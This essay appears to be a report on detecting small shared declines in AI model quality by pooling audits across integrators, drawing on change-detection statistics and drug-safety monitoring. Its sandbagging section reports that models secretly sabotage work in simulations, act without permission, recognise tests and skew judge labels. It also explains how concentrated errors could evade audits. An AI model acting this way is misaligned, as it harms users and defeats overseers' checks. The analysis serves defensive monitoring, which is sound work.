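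Some of the damage may also have outlasted the faults. Programmers probably put code that Claude wrote in March and April 2026 into products that people still use, and restoring the old settings did not correct that code. Kennedy warned that inexperienced developers would not catch the flaws. On 23 April, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers, which gave Claude Code customers some compensation but did not help the people who use the software they built with it.

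## How pooling data makes a small shared shift visible

Pooled monitoring means combining error data from many integrators to look for a shared shift. One integrator can learn almost nothing about a rise of 0.3 percentage points from its 500 monthly audits, but the thousand integrators in the example together audit 500,000 tasks a month. On average, these contain 10,000 harmful errors before the version change and 11,500 after it. The standard error of the total is √(500,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 99 errors, so the increase is about 15 standard errors, which chance alone would practically never produce.

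Pooling makes the shift easier to detect because the new version's extra errors grow in proportion to the number of audited tasks, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number. When integrators combine their data, one's unusually low monthly error count partly offsets another's unusually high one, but the extra errors add up.

| Integrators in the pool | Audited tasks a month | Extra errors | Standard error | Extra errors divided by standard error |
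|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 15 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 150 | 31 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,500 | 99 | 15 |

The noise in the measured error rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, from 0.63 percentage points for one integrator to 0.02 for a thousand.

The pool does not have to include everyone. Sixty-four integrators would take a month to audit the 32,000 tasks needed for a single test for this shift, and the whole group would take two days. The full pool could also detect much smaller shifts. With an alarm set three standard errors above the baseline, it would detect a rise of 0.08 points from a single month of audits about four times out of five.

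If the pooled data triggered an alarm within a month, the damage by then would be at most $2.4 million. A single integrator's CUSUM would take a year to trigger one, and the damage by then would be $28.8 million. In either case, the provider would still have to find and fix the cause.

### Pooling only the alarms

Integrators that don't want to reveal their error counts could report only whether their own check had raised an alarm. If each check had a threshold of 20 errors, an average of three integrators would report an alarm in an ordinary month, and 13 would after the change. An analyst who investigated whenever nine or more reported an alarm would detect the shift in its first month about nine times out of ten, and would have a false alarm about once in 18 years.

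A threshold of 15 errors would work even better than 20. About 80 integrators would get an alarm in an ordinary month and about 180 after the change. The ordinary number varies by only about nine, so the rise is nearly 12 standard errors, compared with about six at a threshold of 20. A single manager would find the extra false alarms annoying, but when pooled, alarms at the lower threshold preserve most of the information in the full counts.

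Liu, Zhang and Mei (2015) point out in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* that a large system can have many false alarms even if each part of it rarely has one. The analyst should therefore not investigate every alarm separately.

### When the shift reaches only some integrators

Adding up all the errors works best if the model gets worse for everyone at once, but often it gets worse for only some. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 hardly affected customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, and a new version that handles claims badly may translate as well as before. Unaffected integrators add noise to the total but no extra errors. If only 100 of the thousand integrators got worse results, the total would rise by 150 errors, or 1.5 standard errors, which an analyst could easily attribute to chance.

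Statisticians call each integrator's series of results a stream. A simple way to monitor many streams is to calculate a CUSUM for each and raise an alarm when the highest one passes a limit. In 2010, Yajun Mei proposed instead raising an alarm when the sum of all the CUSUMs passes a limit.

Adding up the CUSUMs is different from running one CUSUM on the total number of errors. Suppose half the integrators in the example switch to the new version. The group's audits then contain an average of 10,750 errors a month, which is the reference value halfway between 10,000 and 11,500. A CUSUM of the total would have no tendency to rise, because the good results of the 500 unaffected integrators would cancel the evidence from the 500 that got worse. A separate CUSUM for each integrator can't fall below zero, so the unaffected ones cancel much less. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor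 Change-Point Detection*, describe this cancellation as a cause of long delays in an earlier method that combined the streams first.

Mei's sum still includes noise from every unaffected stream. To reduce it, Xie and Siegmund assume that a change affects only a fraction p₀ of the streams, without assuming which ones. For each possible date of the change, their method calculates the evidence ℓ in each stream, which is the logarithm of how much better a change explains the data than no change does. It then converts this evidence into a score:

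score = log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × e^ℓ)

If p₀ is 0.1, evidence of 1 gives a score of 0.16, while evidence of 6 gives 3.7. Strong evidence therefore keeps most of its value, while weak evidence, which is mostly noise, counts for little. The method adds up the scores and raises an alarm if the total for any date passes a limit. Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler version in which streams with CUSUMs below a cut-off count as zero. An integrator with little evidence of a change would then have nothing to send.

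Xie and Siegmund's method looks for one date of change that fits all the streams, whereas Mei's sum allows each stream to change at a different time. In simulations in Chan's *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data* (2015) where the streams changed at different times, a method that assumed a common date detected small shifts as fast as Mei's sum and large ones faster, even though Mei's sum should have the advantage when integrators adopt a new version gradually.

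### How quickly any method could detect a change

Chan also calculated the shortest delay that any method could achieve for a given rate of false alarms. It depends on the number of streams N, the number affected m, and the average time between false alarms γ:

- If m is well above √(N × log γ), a method can detect the change almost immediately.
- If m is between log γ and √(N × log γ), the shortest possible delay grows slowly, in proportion to log N.
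- If m is below log γ, the delay is roughly proportional to (log γ) / m, so it doubles when half as many streams change.

With 10,000 streams and a false alarm every 5,000 steps on average, log γ is about 8.5 and √(N × log γ) is about 290. These boundaries are derived for the limit where the number of streams becomes very large, so they are only approximate for a real group.

Chan's simulations with these settings give the average number of steps before each method detected a change:

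| Streams affected out of 10,000 | Single worst stream | Mei's sum | Chan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Chan's method modifies Xie and Siegmund's. It suits pooled monitoring mainly because it does well for almost any number of affected integrators, and nobody knows that number in advance. Mei's sum detects a shift faster than watching the worst stream when about 1% or more of the streams change. With only 100 streams, Xie and Siegmund found that the two were about equally fast when 5% changed.

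The shifts in the table are one standard deviation, about twice the 0.48 in the example of one integrator's monthly audits. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) tested a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, which is closer to the example's. They monitored 50 streams and set every method's limit to give a false alarm about once in 1,000 steps. When 25 streams changed, Mei's sum detected the change after 8.0 steps on average, while watching for the highest CUSUM took 27.5. When five changed, Mei's sum took 37.2 steps and the highest CUSUM took 44.0.

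Summing works well for a shift that reaches most of a model's users, but not for a fault at one small customer. In these results, the sum needed a limit about seven times as high as a single CUSUM did, because it includes noise from all 50 streams. When 25 CUSUMs rose together, the sum still reached that limit quickly. When only five rose, most of the advantage disappeared, and Chan's results show that summing can be a large disadvantage when only one rises.

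Methods set to the same average time between false alarms can still differ in how likely they are to raise one early on. Xie and Siegmund's method detected a change in five streams fastest, in 33.9 steps, but it had about a 9% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 steps, compared with about 3% for Mei's sum.

### Finding out which integrators are affected

Showing that something has changed takes less evidence than identifying which streams changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas explain that many streams can contribute evidence to a general alarm, but changes in other streams do not prove that a given stream has changed.

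The paper's own method identifies which streams have changed. It requires less evidence from each stream as more of them appear to have changed, while limiting the expected share of identifications that are false. In a simulation where 50 of 100 streams shifted by half a standard deviation, it took 77 steps on average to identify 80% of the shifted streams. If each step were a month of audits, that would be more than six years. Checking every stream separately was slightly faster, but it gave at least one false alarm in 97% of runs where nothing had changed.

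A provider could therefore learn from pooled data that its model had become worse long before most integrators could use the same data to learn whether they were affected. This delay would matter less if the provider could repair the model for everyone, but an integrator that wanted to contact customers about wrong decisions would probably have to recheck its own past cases.

### Integrators with different definitions and baselines

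So far, every integrator in the example has defined errors the same way. In practice, one insurer might count only refusals that patients overturn on appeal, while another counts any departure from its policy wording. Their error rates would differ even if their models worked equally well, and a change in the pool's membership could look like a change in the model. Suppose 900 integrators record errors in 1.5% of tasks and 100 stricter ones record 6.5%, for an average of 2.0%. If another 70 strict integrators joined, the average would rise to 2.3% without any model getting worse.

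The main remedy is to compare each integrator with its own past. The analyst subtracts the number of errors each integrator would normally find from the number it found, and adds up the differences. A strict integrator has a high baseline as well as a high count, so it doesn't distort the total by joining. Each integrator still has to keep its definition of an error the same. If a hundred integrators adopted a stricter definition in the same month, their counts would rise as they would after a real shift.

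Pooling also makes the baselines more accurate, because the integrators' errors in estimating them mostly cancel. After a year of audits, the standard error of the baseline is 0.18 percentage points for one integrator but about 0.006 for the average of a thousand. The group would need only one month of audits before the version change as a baseline, since comparing that month with the next would put the shift about ten standard errors above zero. A pool could therefore produce a result before the provider released another version.

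The integrators' changes to their own systems cancel in the same way, provided they are unrelated. Suppose that new instructions, filters or customers typically move each integrator's error rate by half a percentage point in either direction. That movement is larger than the shift, so it would hide the shift from any single integrator. Averaged across the thousand, these changes typically move the error rate by only about 0.016 points, and the shift would still put it almost 12 standard errors above the baseline.

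But the square-root rule fails when the noise is shared. A tax deadline or a flu season can bring harder cases to many integrators at once. If such causes typically move the whole group's error rate by 0.1 points from month to month, the shift is only about three standard errors above the baseline, no matter how many integrators join. Liu and colleagues recommend estimating these common patterns first and monitoring what remains, but this requires past data and works only for patterns that recur, whereas a comparison group can also deal with new ones.

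### The model version as the common exposure

Epidemiologists look for an exposure that the people who fell ill have in common, such as a drug or a contaminated well. When organisations share a shift, the model version is the natural exposure to examine.

If integrators switch to the new version at different times, the analyst can align their data by switch date instead of calendar month. Suppose a sixth of the integrators in the example switch each month. In the first month, those who switched make 250 extra errors, which is 2.5 standard errors of the whole group's total. When the analyst counts only their audits, the same 250 errors are about six standard errors above the baseline. As more integrators switch, the analyst can pool their first months on the new version, even if those months are half a year apart.

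The integrators still on the old version can act as a comparison group. Suppose a flu season raises everyone's error rate by 0.2 points in the month when half the integrators switch. The error rate rises by 0.5 points for those who switched and by 0.2 for those who did not. The difference, 0.3 points, came from the new version. With only one month of audits before the switch and one after, it would be about five standard errors from zero. The comparison is less precise than the simple total because it uses four noisy measurements, but it keeps the effect of the flu season from being mistaken for a shift caused by the new version.

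Comparing integrators on the new version with those still on the old one can still mislead if the early switchers differ from the rest. They may have more engineers, or take on harder work because they expect the new version to cope with it. Many will also rewrite their instructions on the day they switch, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the new version and the new instructions. A provider could largely remove the differences between early switchers and the rest by choosing at random which integrators get the new version first. If it withdraws the old version for everyone on the same day, the comparison becomes impossible.

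Each integrator would need to record which version handled each task, and that might not be enough. Anthropic's three faults of 2025 were in the systems that ran Claude, so the version name would not have revealed them. Grouping the data by cloud service as well would have helped with the routing fault.

### What pooled data revealed about Vioxx

Pooled data could have revealed the harm from the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) years earlier. Merck introduced the drug in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it. Older patients often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor could rarely tell whether the drug had caused a particular patient's heart attack. The usual system of collecting reports from doctors and patients is poor at detecting such common events and misses more than 90% of serious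 side effects, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and five colleagues later pooled 30 trials that had compared Vioxx with a placebo. The trials had 20,152 participants in all, but the smallest had only 17 and the largest 2,586, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been* Identified Sooner. The researchers added the trials in the order in which they had finished, to find out what an analyst could have known at each date. A ratio of 1 means that Vioxx did not change the risk of death or of a heart attack, stroke or similar event:

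| Data available by | Risk with Vioxx divided by risk with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The earliest estimate was the highest but also the least reliable. By June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, the pooled data suggested a 35% higher risk, close to the final figure of 43%.

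The evidence from June 2001 was borderline, since the confidence interval extended down to no effect. Each additional look at accumulating data also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the researchers already knew the outcome when they did their analysis. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that Merck's spokesman called their methods flawed and that all six researchers had worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck.

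*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a separate analysis published in the Lancet in 2004, supports their main conclusion. It also included trials comparing Vioxx (rofecoxib) with other painkillers. By the end of 2000, the trials it included had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk of a heart attack was 2.3 times as high with Vioxx as in the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33).

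There had already been signs of the danger in one large trial. In results submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The trial alone could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The Lancet analysis could, because Vioxx looked about equally risky whichever treatment it was compared with, and naproxen's protective effect was too small to explain the gap. An analyst comparing two versions of an AI model could face the same ambiguity, and would also do better with several comparison groups.

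Outside researchers could not have carried out Ross's analysis in 2001, because six of the trials were unpublished and became available only through lawsuits. According to MDedge, those six trials included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials completed before the one that led to the withdrawal. Merck had all the data, just as an AI provider has the dates of all its version changes.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that British patient records could also have revealed the risk. Comparing patients with their own past gave a statistically clear result two years after the drug's launch, a year sooner than comparing them with other patients. This supports comparing integrators with their own past, but the method's estimate fell from almost four times the risk at two years to 1.8 times with all five years of data. Because the drug was new, patients were probably more likely to be taking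 it in later months than in earlier ones even if it was harmless, which could exaggerate the result.

The same study gives a rough total of about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes, based on 80 million patients and one trial's finding of 16 extra cases per 1,000. The estimate is probably too high, because many people took Vioxx only briefly, and in the British data the risk was clearly higher only after more than three months of continuous use.

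### How Sentinel asks questions without moving records

In 2007, three years after the withdrawal, a US law required the FDA to build a system to actively look for risks from medicines already on sale. That system, Sentinel, was collecting new data on 128.7 million people by April 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

Sentinel has no central store of patient records. Its data partners are healthcare organisations that hold billing information and electronic health records, and they keep control of their own data, as Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains. A study has four steps:

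1. Each partner converts its records into a common format, so that a diagnosis or prescription appears in the same way everywhere, and the data go through quality checks.
2. The Sentinel Operations Center writes a question as a computer program and sends it to the partners.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers, behind its own firewall.
4. The partners send back the results, usually as summaries that do not identify patients, and the centre combines them.

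Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* calls this a distributed data approach. Integrators could use it too. Whoever ran the pool might ask each integrator how many tasks it had audited and how many errors it had found in the month before and the month after it adopted a certain model version. Each integrator would send four numbers and keep its customers' files on its own computers.

The first step would be harder for integrators because there is no list of AI errors equivalent to the standard codes that medical records already use for many diagnoses and drugs. Even with those codes, Sentinel needs detailed rules and checks before it can use a partner's data, as *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024) describes. A pool of integrators could start with far fewer rules and checks if it only compared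 each integrator with its own past.

### What Sentinel has found and missed

The FDA counts 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 changes to drug labels and four public safety announcements. In one case, doctors published a report about a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel's pooled data to help establish how often this happened in children and, after considering other evidence too, approved new warnings. A doctor, rather than Sentinel, had first noticed the problem.

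Sentinel has a shorter record of discovering risks that nobody suspected. After trials in 2022, the FDA began to scan the data routinely for unexpected side effects of widely used new drugs. By the 2025 assessment, the scans had produced two statistical alerts, and the FDA closed both after deciding that neither needed further evaluation. Most results matched what clinical trials had already found. The published figures don't show whether the new drugs were as safe as expected or the scans missed something.

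More often, the FDA knows in advance that it cannot answer a question with Sentinel. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) attributes most of these cases to gaps in the methods or the limits of insurance claims. For example, a claim records that a patient had a test, but often not the result. The FDA has found that linking claims to fuller medical records can solve many of these problems. A government notice on HigherGov describes the agency's plans for a new version, Sentinel 3.0, covering at least 100 million people.

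Integrators' records have a similar gap, because their software logs when the model answered and what the answer cost, but rarely whether it was right. Pooling more of these logs would not help, because the square-root rule applies only to random noise. If reviewers at all thousand integrators overlook the same kind of wrongly refused claim, the 500,000 pooled audits will miss it just as one integrator's 500 would.

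## If a model lowers the quality of its work on purpose

A fault such as Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 causes errors regardless of how much harm each one does. A model that lowered the quality of its work on purpose could make its errors where they would do the most harm and where people check least. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The term means that the model could have done the task better and that doing it badly serves some goal the model acquired in training, whether or not the model is conscious.

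The estimate of $2.4 million a month for the thousand integrators relies on the average cost of an error and the average share of errors that nobody catches. If a model chose which errors to make, both averages could be far too low. The model could also do great damage with very few errors, so a low error rate would no longer be evidence of low damage.

Deliberate errors would be harder to repair, too. Engineers who find an accidental fault can usually correct it for every customer at once. But if they trained a model to avoid only the deliberate errors that auditors had found, the goal behind those errors might remain.

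### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

Anthropic has repeatedly assessed whether its models would sabotage work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company raised its rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

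These ratings cover catastrophic risks, such as a model tampering with safety research and so making a later disaster more likely. They do not measure the chance that a model will handle insurance claims slightly worse. The April assessment is also limited to the model's use inside Anthropic, because few outside customers had access to it.

The April assessment describes one danger that does resemble a small shift, in which a model sandbags, or does slightly poor work on purpose, across many safety research tasks. Anthropic reasons that rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but would hardly raise the risk of disaster. Researchers would very probably notice frequent, severe sandbagging, because they watch the quality of Claude's work closely. Staff also review important results. For projects that are somebody's main priority, the company thinks sandbagging is unlikely to lead to fundamentally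 wrong conclusions or to make an experiment take more than four times as long.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that harm too small to notice is also too small to matter. That is plausible within one company but much less plausible across a thousand integrators, because unnoticed errors add up and few people check the model's work as closely as a researcher would.

Anthropic also uses SHADE-Arena to test whether its models can complete a hidden side task alongside their assigned one without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the test may be unrealistically hard because the instructions themselves contain the secret. It also says the model can probably recognise the test, so it cannot rule out that the model held back. Bengio and colleagues also report that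 models across the industry increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Even a perfect result on SHADE-Arena would not show whether a model makes small deliberate errors. Anthropic acknowledges that mild sandbagging is simple enough to do without written reasoning, and that it may look like innocent mistakes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found the evidence generally clear but several supporting claims weak without further analysis. METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is good evidence against dramatic sabotage but not against a small rise in errors, which would not cause a major incident.

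### Sabotage in simulations

Some models sabotage work in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through a scenario set in a fictional AI company, where the model had reason to object to an experiment it was running. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models did not do so in any of their 200 runs.

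Open interference was more common. Opus 4.6, for instance, changed or halted the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. An integrator can deal with this much more easily, because it at least knows the task is not finished.

The experiments show that a current model can secretly lower the quality of its work when it has a strong objection. Routine insurance claims or product descriptions would seem to give it much less to object to. The counts don't measure how often models sabotage real work, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that model wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. A model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16% in that scenario.

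### The largest shift that could stay hidden

An auditor cannot observe a model's goals, but can calculate how many extra errors the model could make before an alarm became likely. For an alarm set three standard errors above the baseline, the calculation is:

largest hidden shift ≈ (3 + 0.84) × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the baseline error rate and n is the number of audited tasks. A shift of three standard errors would raise the alarm only about half the time, because random variation would put the other half of samples below the threshold. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the shift raises the chance of detection to about 80%. A shift larger than about 3.84 standard errors is therefore unlikely to stay hidden.

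For one integrator's 500 monthly audits, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points and the largest hidden shift is roughly 2.4 points. The exact limit is closer to 2.7 points because noise increases slightly as errors become more common. For the group's 500,000 pooled audits, the largest hidden shift is about 0.08 points. These limits apply to one month. If a shift lasted a year and the baseline was accurate, the integrator's 6,000 audits would reduce its limit to about 0.7 points.

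At the pooled limit, a model could add about 15,000 errors a month across the group and do about $600,000 of damage, a quarter of the damage in the original example. Without a comparison group, shared monthly swings of 0.1 points, such as those from a flu season, would raise the limit to about 0.4 points.

The calculation also assumes that auditors choose cases at random. If they mostly check long or unusual cases, a good result is weak evidence about short, ordinary ones. Auditors should draw the sample after the model has finished the work, so that nothing in a task can indicate whether anyone will check it.

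Pooled audits also work only if reviewers can recognise the right answer. They cannot reveal a kind of error that all reviewers miss, and a model that makes errors on purpose might favour that kind.

Using another AI model as the reviewer may introduce a new bias. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Mythos Preview was told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was told this about the opposite label.

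A stricter definition of compliance reduced the rate of wrong labels under the original warning from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. The researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, so the figures do not apply to ordinary grading. But they are a reason to have people regrade a random sample of an AI judge's decisions, particularly if a provider will use those decisions for training.

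### When a few errors do most of the damage

The calculation puts an upper limit on the number of hidden errors, but it limits the damage only if errors cost about the same. Suppose one task in 1,000 is critical, perhaps because it decides whether a patient gets urgent treatment, and an uncaught error there costs $10,000. An error in any other task costs $40, so the average is still about $50. As before, people catch one error in five.

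| Where the extra errors fall | Extra errors a month | Rise in the average error rate | Damage a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all tasks | 60,000 | 0.3 points | $2.4 million |
| Evenly, at the pooled limit | 15,000 | 0.08 points | $0.6 million |
| Only on critical tasks | 2,000 | 0.01 points | $16 million |
| Only on critical tasks, at the pooled limit | 15,000 | 0.08 points | $120 million |

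By making 2,000 errors on critical tasks, the model would do almost seven times as much damage as the original shift did, with one-thirtieth as many errors. The pooled audits would contain about 50 more errors than usual, which is only half a standard error, so an auditor looking only at the total would almost certainly miss the increase.

The auditor could find the extra errors by counting critical tasks separately. About 500 of the group's 500,000 audited tasks would be critical. If their usual error rate is also 2%, they would contain 10 errors in an ordinary month and 60 after the change, far above the alarm threshold of 20. No integrator could do this alone, because its audit sample would contain a critical task only about once every two months.

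Better still, integrators could check every critical task. Each integrator has only 20 a month, which would take a reviewer about 100 minutes, and the reviewer could correct errors before they caused harm. This works only if people know in advance which tasks are critical. For example, a model summarising thousands of routine customer emails might omit a warning about a dangerous product from one of the summaries.

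### Whether further training would correct the model

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which continued training should be able to correct a badly behaved model. He called a situation "low-stakes" if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average performance over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the model. If the model starts to do worse, developers train it on its recent decisions, and it improves before the losses become serious.

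Christiano expressed this as a limit on the total loss compared with a model that works as intended. The loss should grow no faster than in proportion to:

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the model makes before training can use a result, and T is the total number of decisions. If T quadruples, the limit doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for simpler learning problems. Christiano offered reasons to expect a similar limit for neural networks, but no proof.

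The formula also shows why a widely used model is a difficult case. A one-month delay covers 20,000 decisions at one integrator but 20 million across the group. This does not refute the argument, because the benefits of using the model also grow with the group. But a decision can be low-stakes for every integrator while the total damage before a correction is large. The limit is higher still for critical tasks, because raising the greatest possible cost of a decision from $50 to $10,000 raises the limit 200-fold.

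Continued training can correct only errors that somebody measures. If reviewers approve a plausible but wrong refusal, training on their judgments will teach the model to produce more refusals like it. Christiano acknowledged that developers cannot calculate the true value of every decision, since some consequences become clear only years later.

The damage must also be reversible. An insurer can refund a wrong charge, but retraining the model does not help a patient who died because treatment came too late. Decisions about urgent treatment therefore fall outside Christiano's definition, as do cases where AI systems quickly corrupt their own training. His argument is fairly convincing for disputed charges and product descriptions, but offers little reassurance about emergency medicine.

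Christiano proposed low-stakes settings as a simpler research problem, without claiming that they are safe. He warned that a situation could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

### How likely deliberate degradation is

Any particular decline in a model's work is far more likely to come from an ordinary fault than from sabotage. The declines that Anthropic and OpenAI have explained since 2025 had causes such as server faults, changed settings and training on users' ratings. In its April assessment, Anthropic reported no evidence that Mythos Preview consistently pursued harmful goals, and thought the model very unlikely to be secretive enough to undermine research often and unnoticed. An integrator whose error rate rises has much more reason to suspect the new model version, its own instructions or its data than sabotage.

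Other declines may have gone unnoticed, though, since developers can miss even obvious problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz cites a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a later review.

Mowshowitz also objects that the assessment leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes", so its later ratings do not cover the most common cause of a shared shift. Mowshowitz expects conscious sandbagging to be discovered eventually, but thinks poor work from something like a lack of motivation is harder to catch. He thinks this already happens to some extent, though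 probably not enough to be a serious problem yet. The resulting errors would count the same in a pool, whatever their cause.

Even if deliberate degradation is rare, it could account for much of the expected damage. Suppose an ordinary shift costs the group $2.4 million a month and lasts two months, while deliberate errors on critical tasks cost $16 million a month and stay hidden for two years. The ordinary shift would cost $4.8 million in total and the deliberate errors $384 million, so the expected damage would be equal even if the deliberate case were 80 times less likely. Nobody knows the real odds or how long such errors would stay hidden. But the same pooled audits can detect both kinds of decline, and guarding against deliberate errors would mainly require each integrator to spend an extra 100 minutes a month checking its critical tasks.

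## Who could run pooled monitoring, and what each would see

Pooled monitoring needs an operator to collect error counts, look for a shared rise and warn somebody who can act. No single organisation holds all the information needed. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes information about AI in use as split among the hosts that serve a model, the companies that build applications on it, the users of those applications and the people affected by the results.

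| Possible operator | Data it holds | What it cannot see | Reason to look | Who acts on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Requests, answers and dates of version changes | Usually, whether an answer was right | Keeping its customers | The provider, for everyone at once |
| Integrators in one sector | Audits, corrections and complaints | Other sectors and unannounced changes to the model | Reducing their own losses | Each integrator for itself, or the provider if they persuade it |
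| Regulator | Complaints, incident reports and whatever the law lets it demand | Most ordinary errors, and who uses which model | Protecting the public | The provider, under pressure or by order |
| Public reporting body | People's accounts of harm | Errors that nobody notices, and the number of tasks | Harm to outsiders | The provider or integrator, if the body persuades it |
| Insurer | Claims and application forms | Losses that its policies do not cover | Avoiding many claims at once | The insurer, but only by changing prices or terms |

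### Providers

A provider could act fastest, because it can restore an old version for every customer. It rarely knows whether an answer was right, but it might detect a change in the error rate from how people react. Suppose users ask again after 5% of good answers and 30% of harmful errors. In the example of the thousand integrators, which together handle 20 million tasks a month, monthly repeat requests would rise from 1,100,000 to 1,115,000 after the version change. Random variation is typically about 1,000, so the rise would be as clear as it is in the group's pooled audits.

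But the increase is only 1.4%, and a chattier model or a redesigned button could cause one just as large. The provider would know that something had changed, but not whether anybody was worse off. In automated work, there may be no user to ask again.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without staff reading individual conversations. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain that Clio groups a fixed batch of conversations by similarity, and Claude then labels each group. A group labelled "insurance claims" would help Anthropic decide what to test, but would not show how many claims Claude got wrong. Dai and colleagues add that it is unclear from public information whether Clio can identify trends that develop over time.

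Some business customers do not let a provider keep any of their data. If 200 of the thousand integrators had such terms and the model got worse for everyone, the provider could still easily detect the change from the other 800. But if those 200 were health insurers and the model got worse only at processing health claims, the provider's records would contain none of the extra errors. Customers with sensitive work are the most likely to insist on such terms, so the missing data would often cover the most harmful mistakes.

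When a customer reaches a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the records instead of the developer. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault hardly affected customers on two such clouds, so a useful comparison would have needed figures from all three companies.

Nobody has a central view of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It calls for monitoring of the whole AI ecosystem, mainly with misuse in mind. For small errors, open weights have the advantage that an integrator running its own copy gets a new version only when it chooses one, and can keep the old files for as long as it likes. An integrator that rents the model from a hosting company loses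 this protection, because the host can change the software that runs the model.

A provider also has mixed motives, because it wants to find faults before its customers do, but publishing them would help its competitors. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information voluntarily with public bodies. If a provider ran the pool alone, it could decide privately that a faster model was worth an error rate 0.3 percentage points higher, and no customer could object.

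### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies let outside assessors work inside them from late 2026. In principle, an assessor could check whether a new version had made customers' work worse, but the published terms don't assign this task to anyone.

At Anthropic, a team from METR has access similar to an employee's and publishes its own risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

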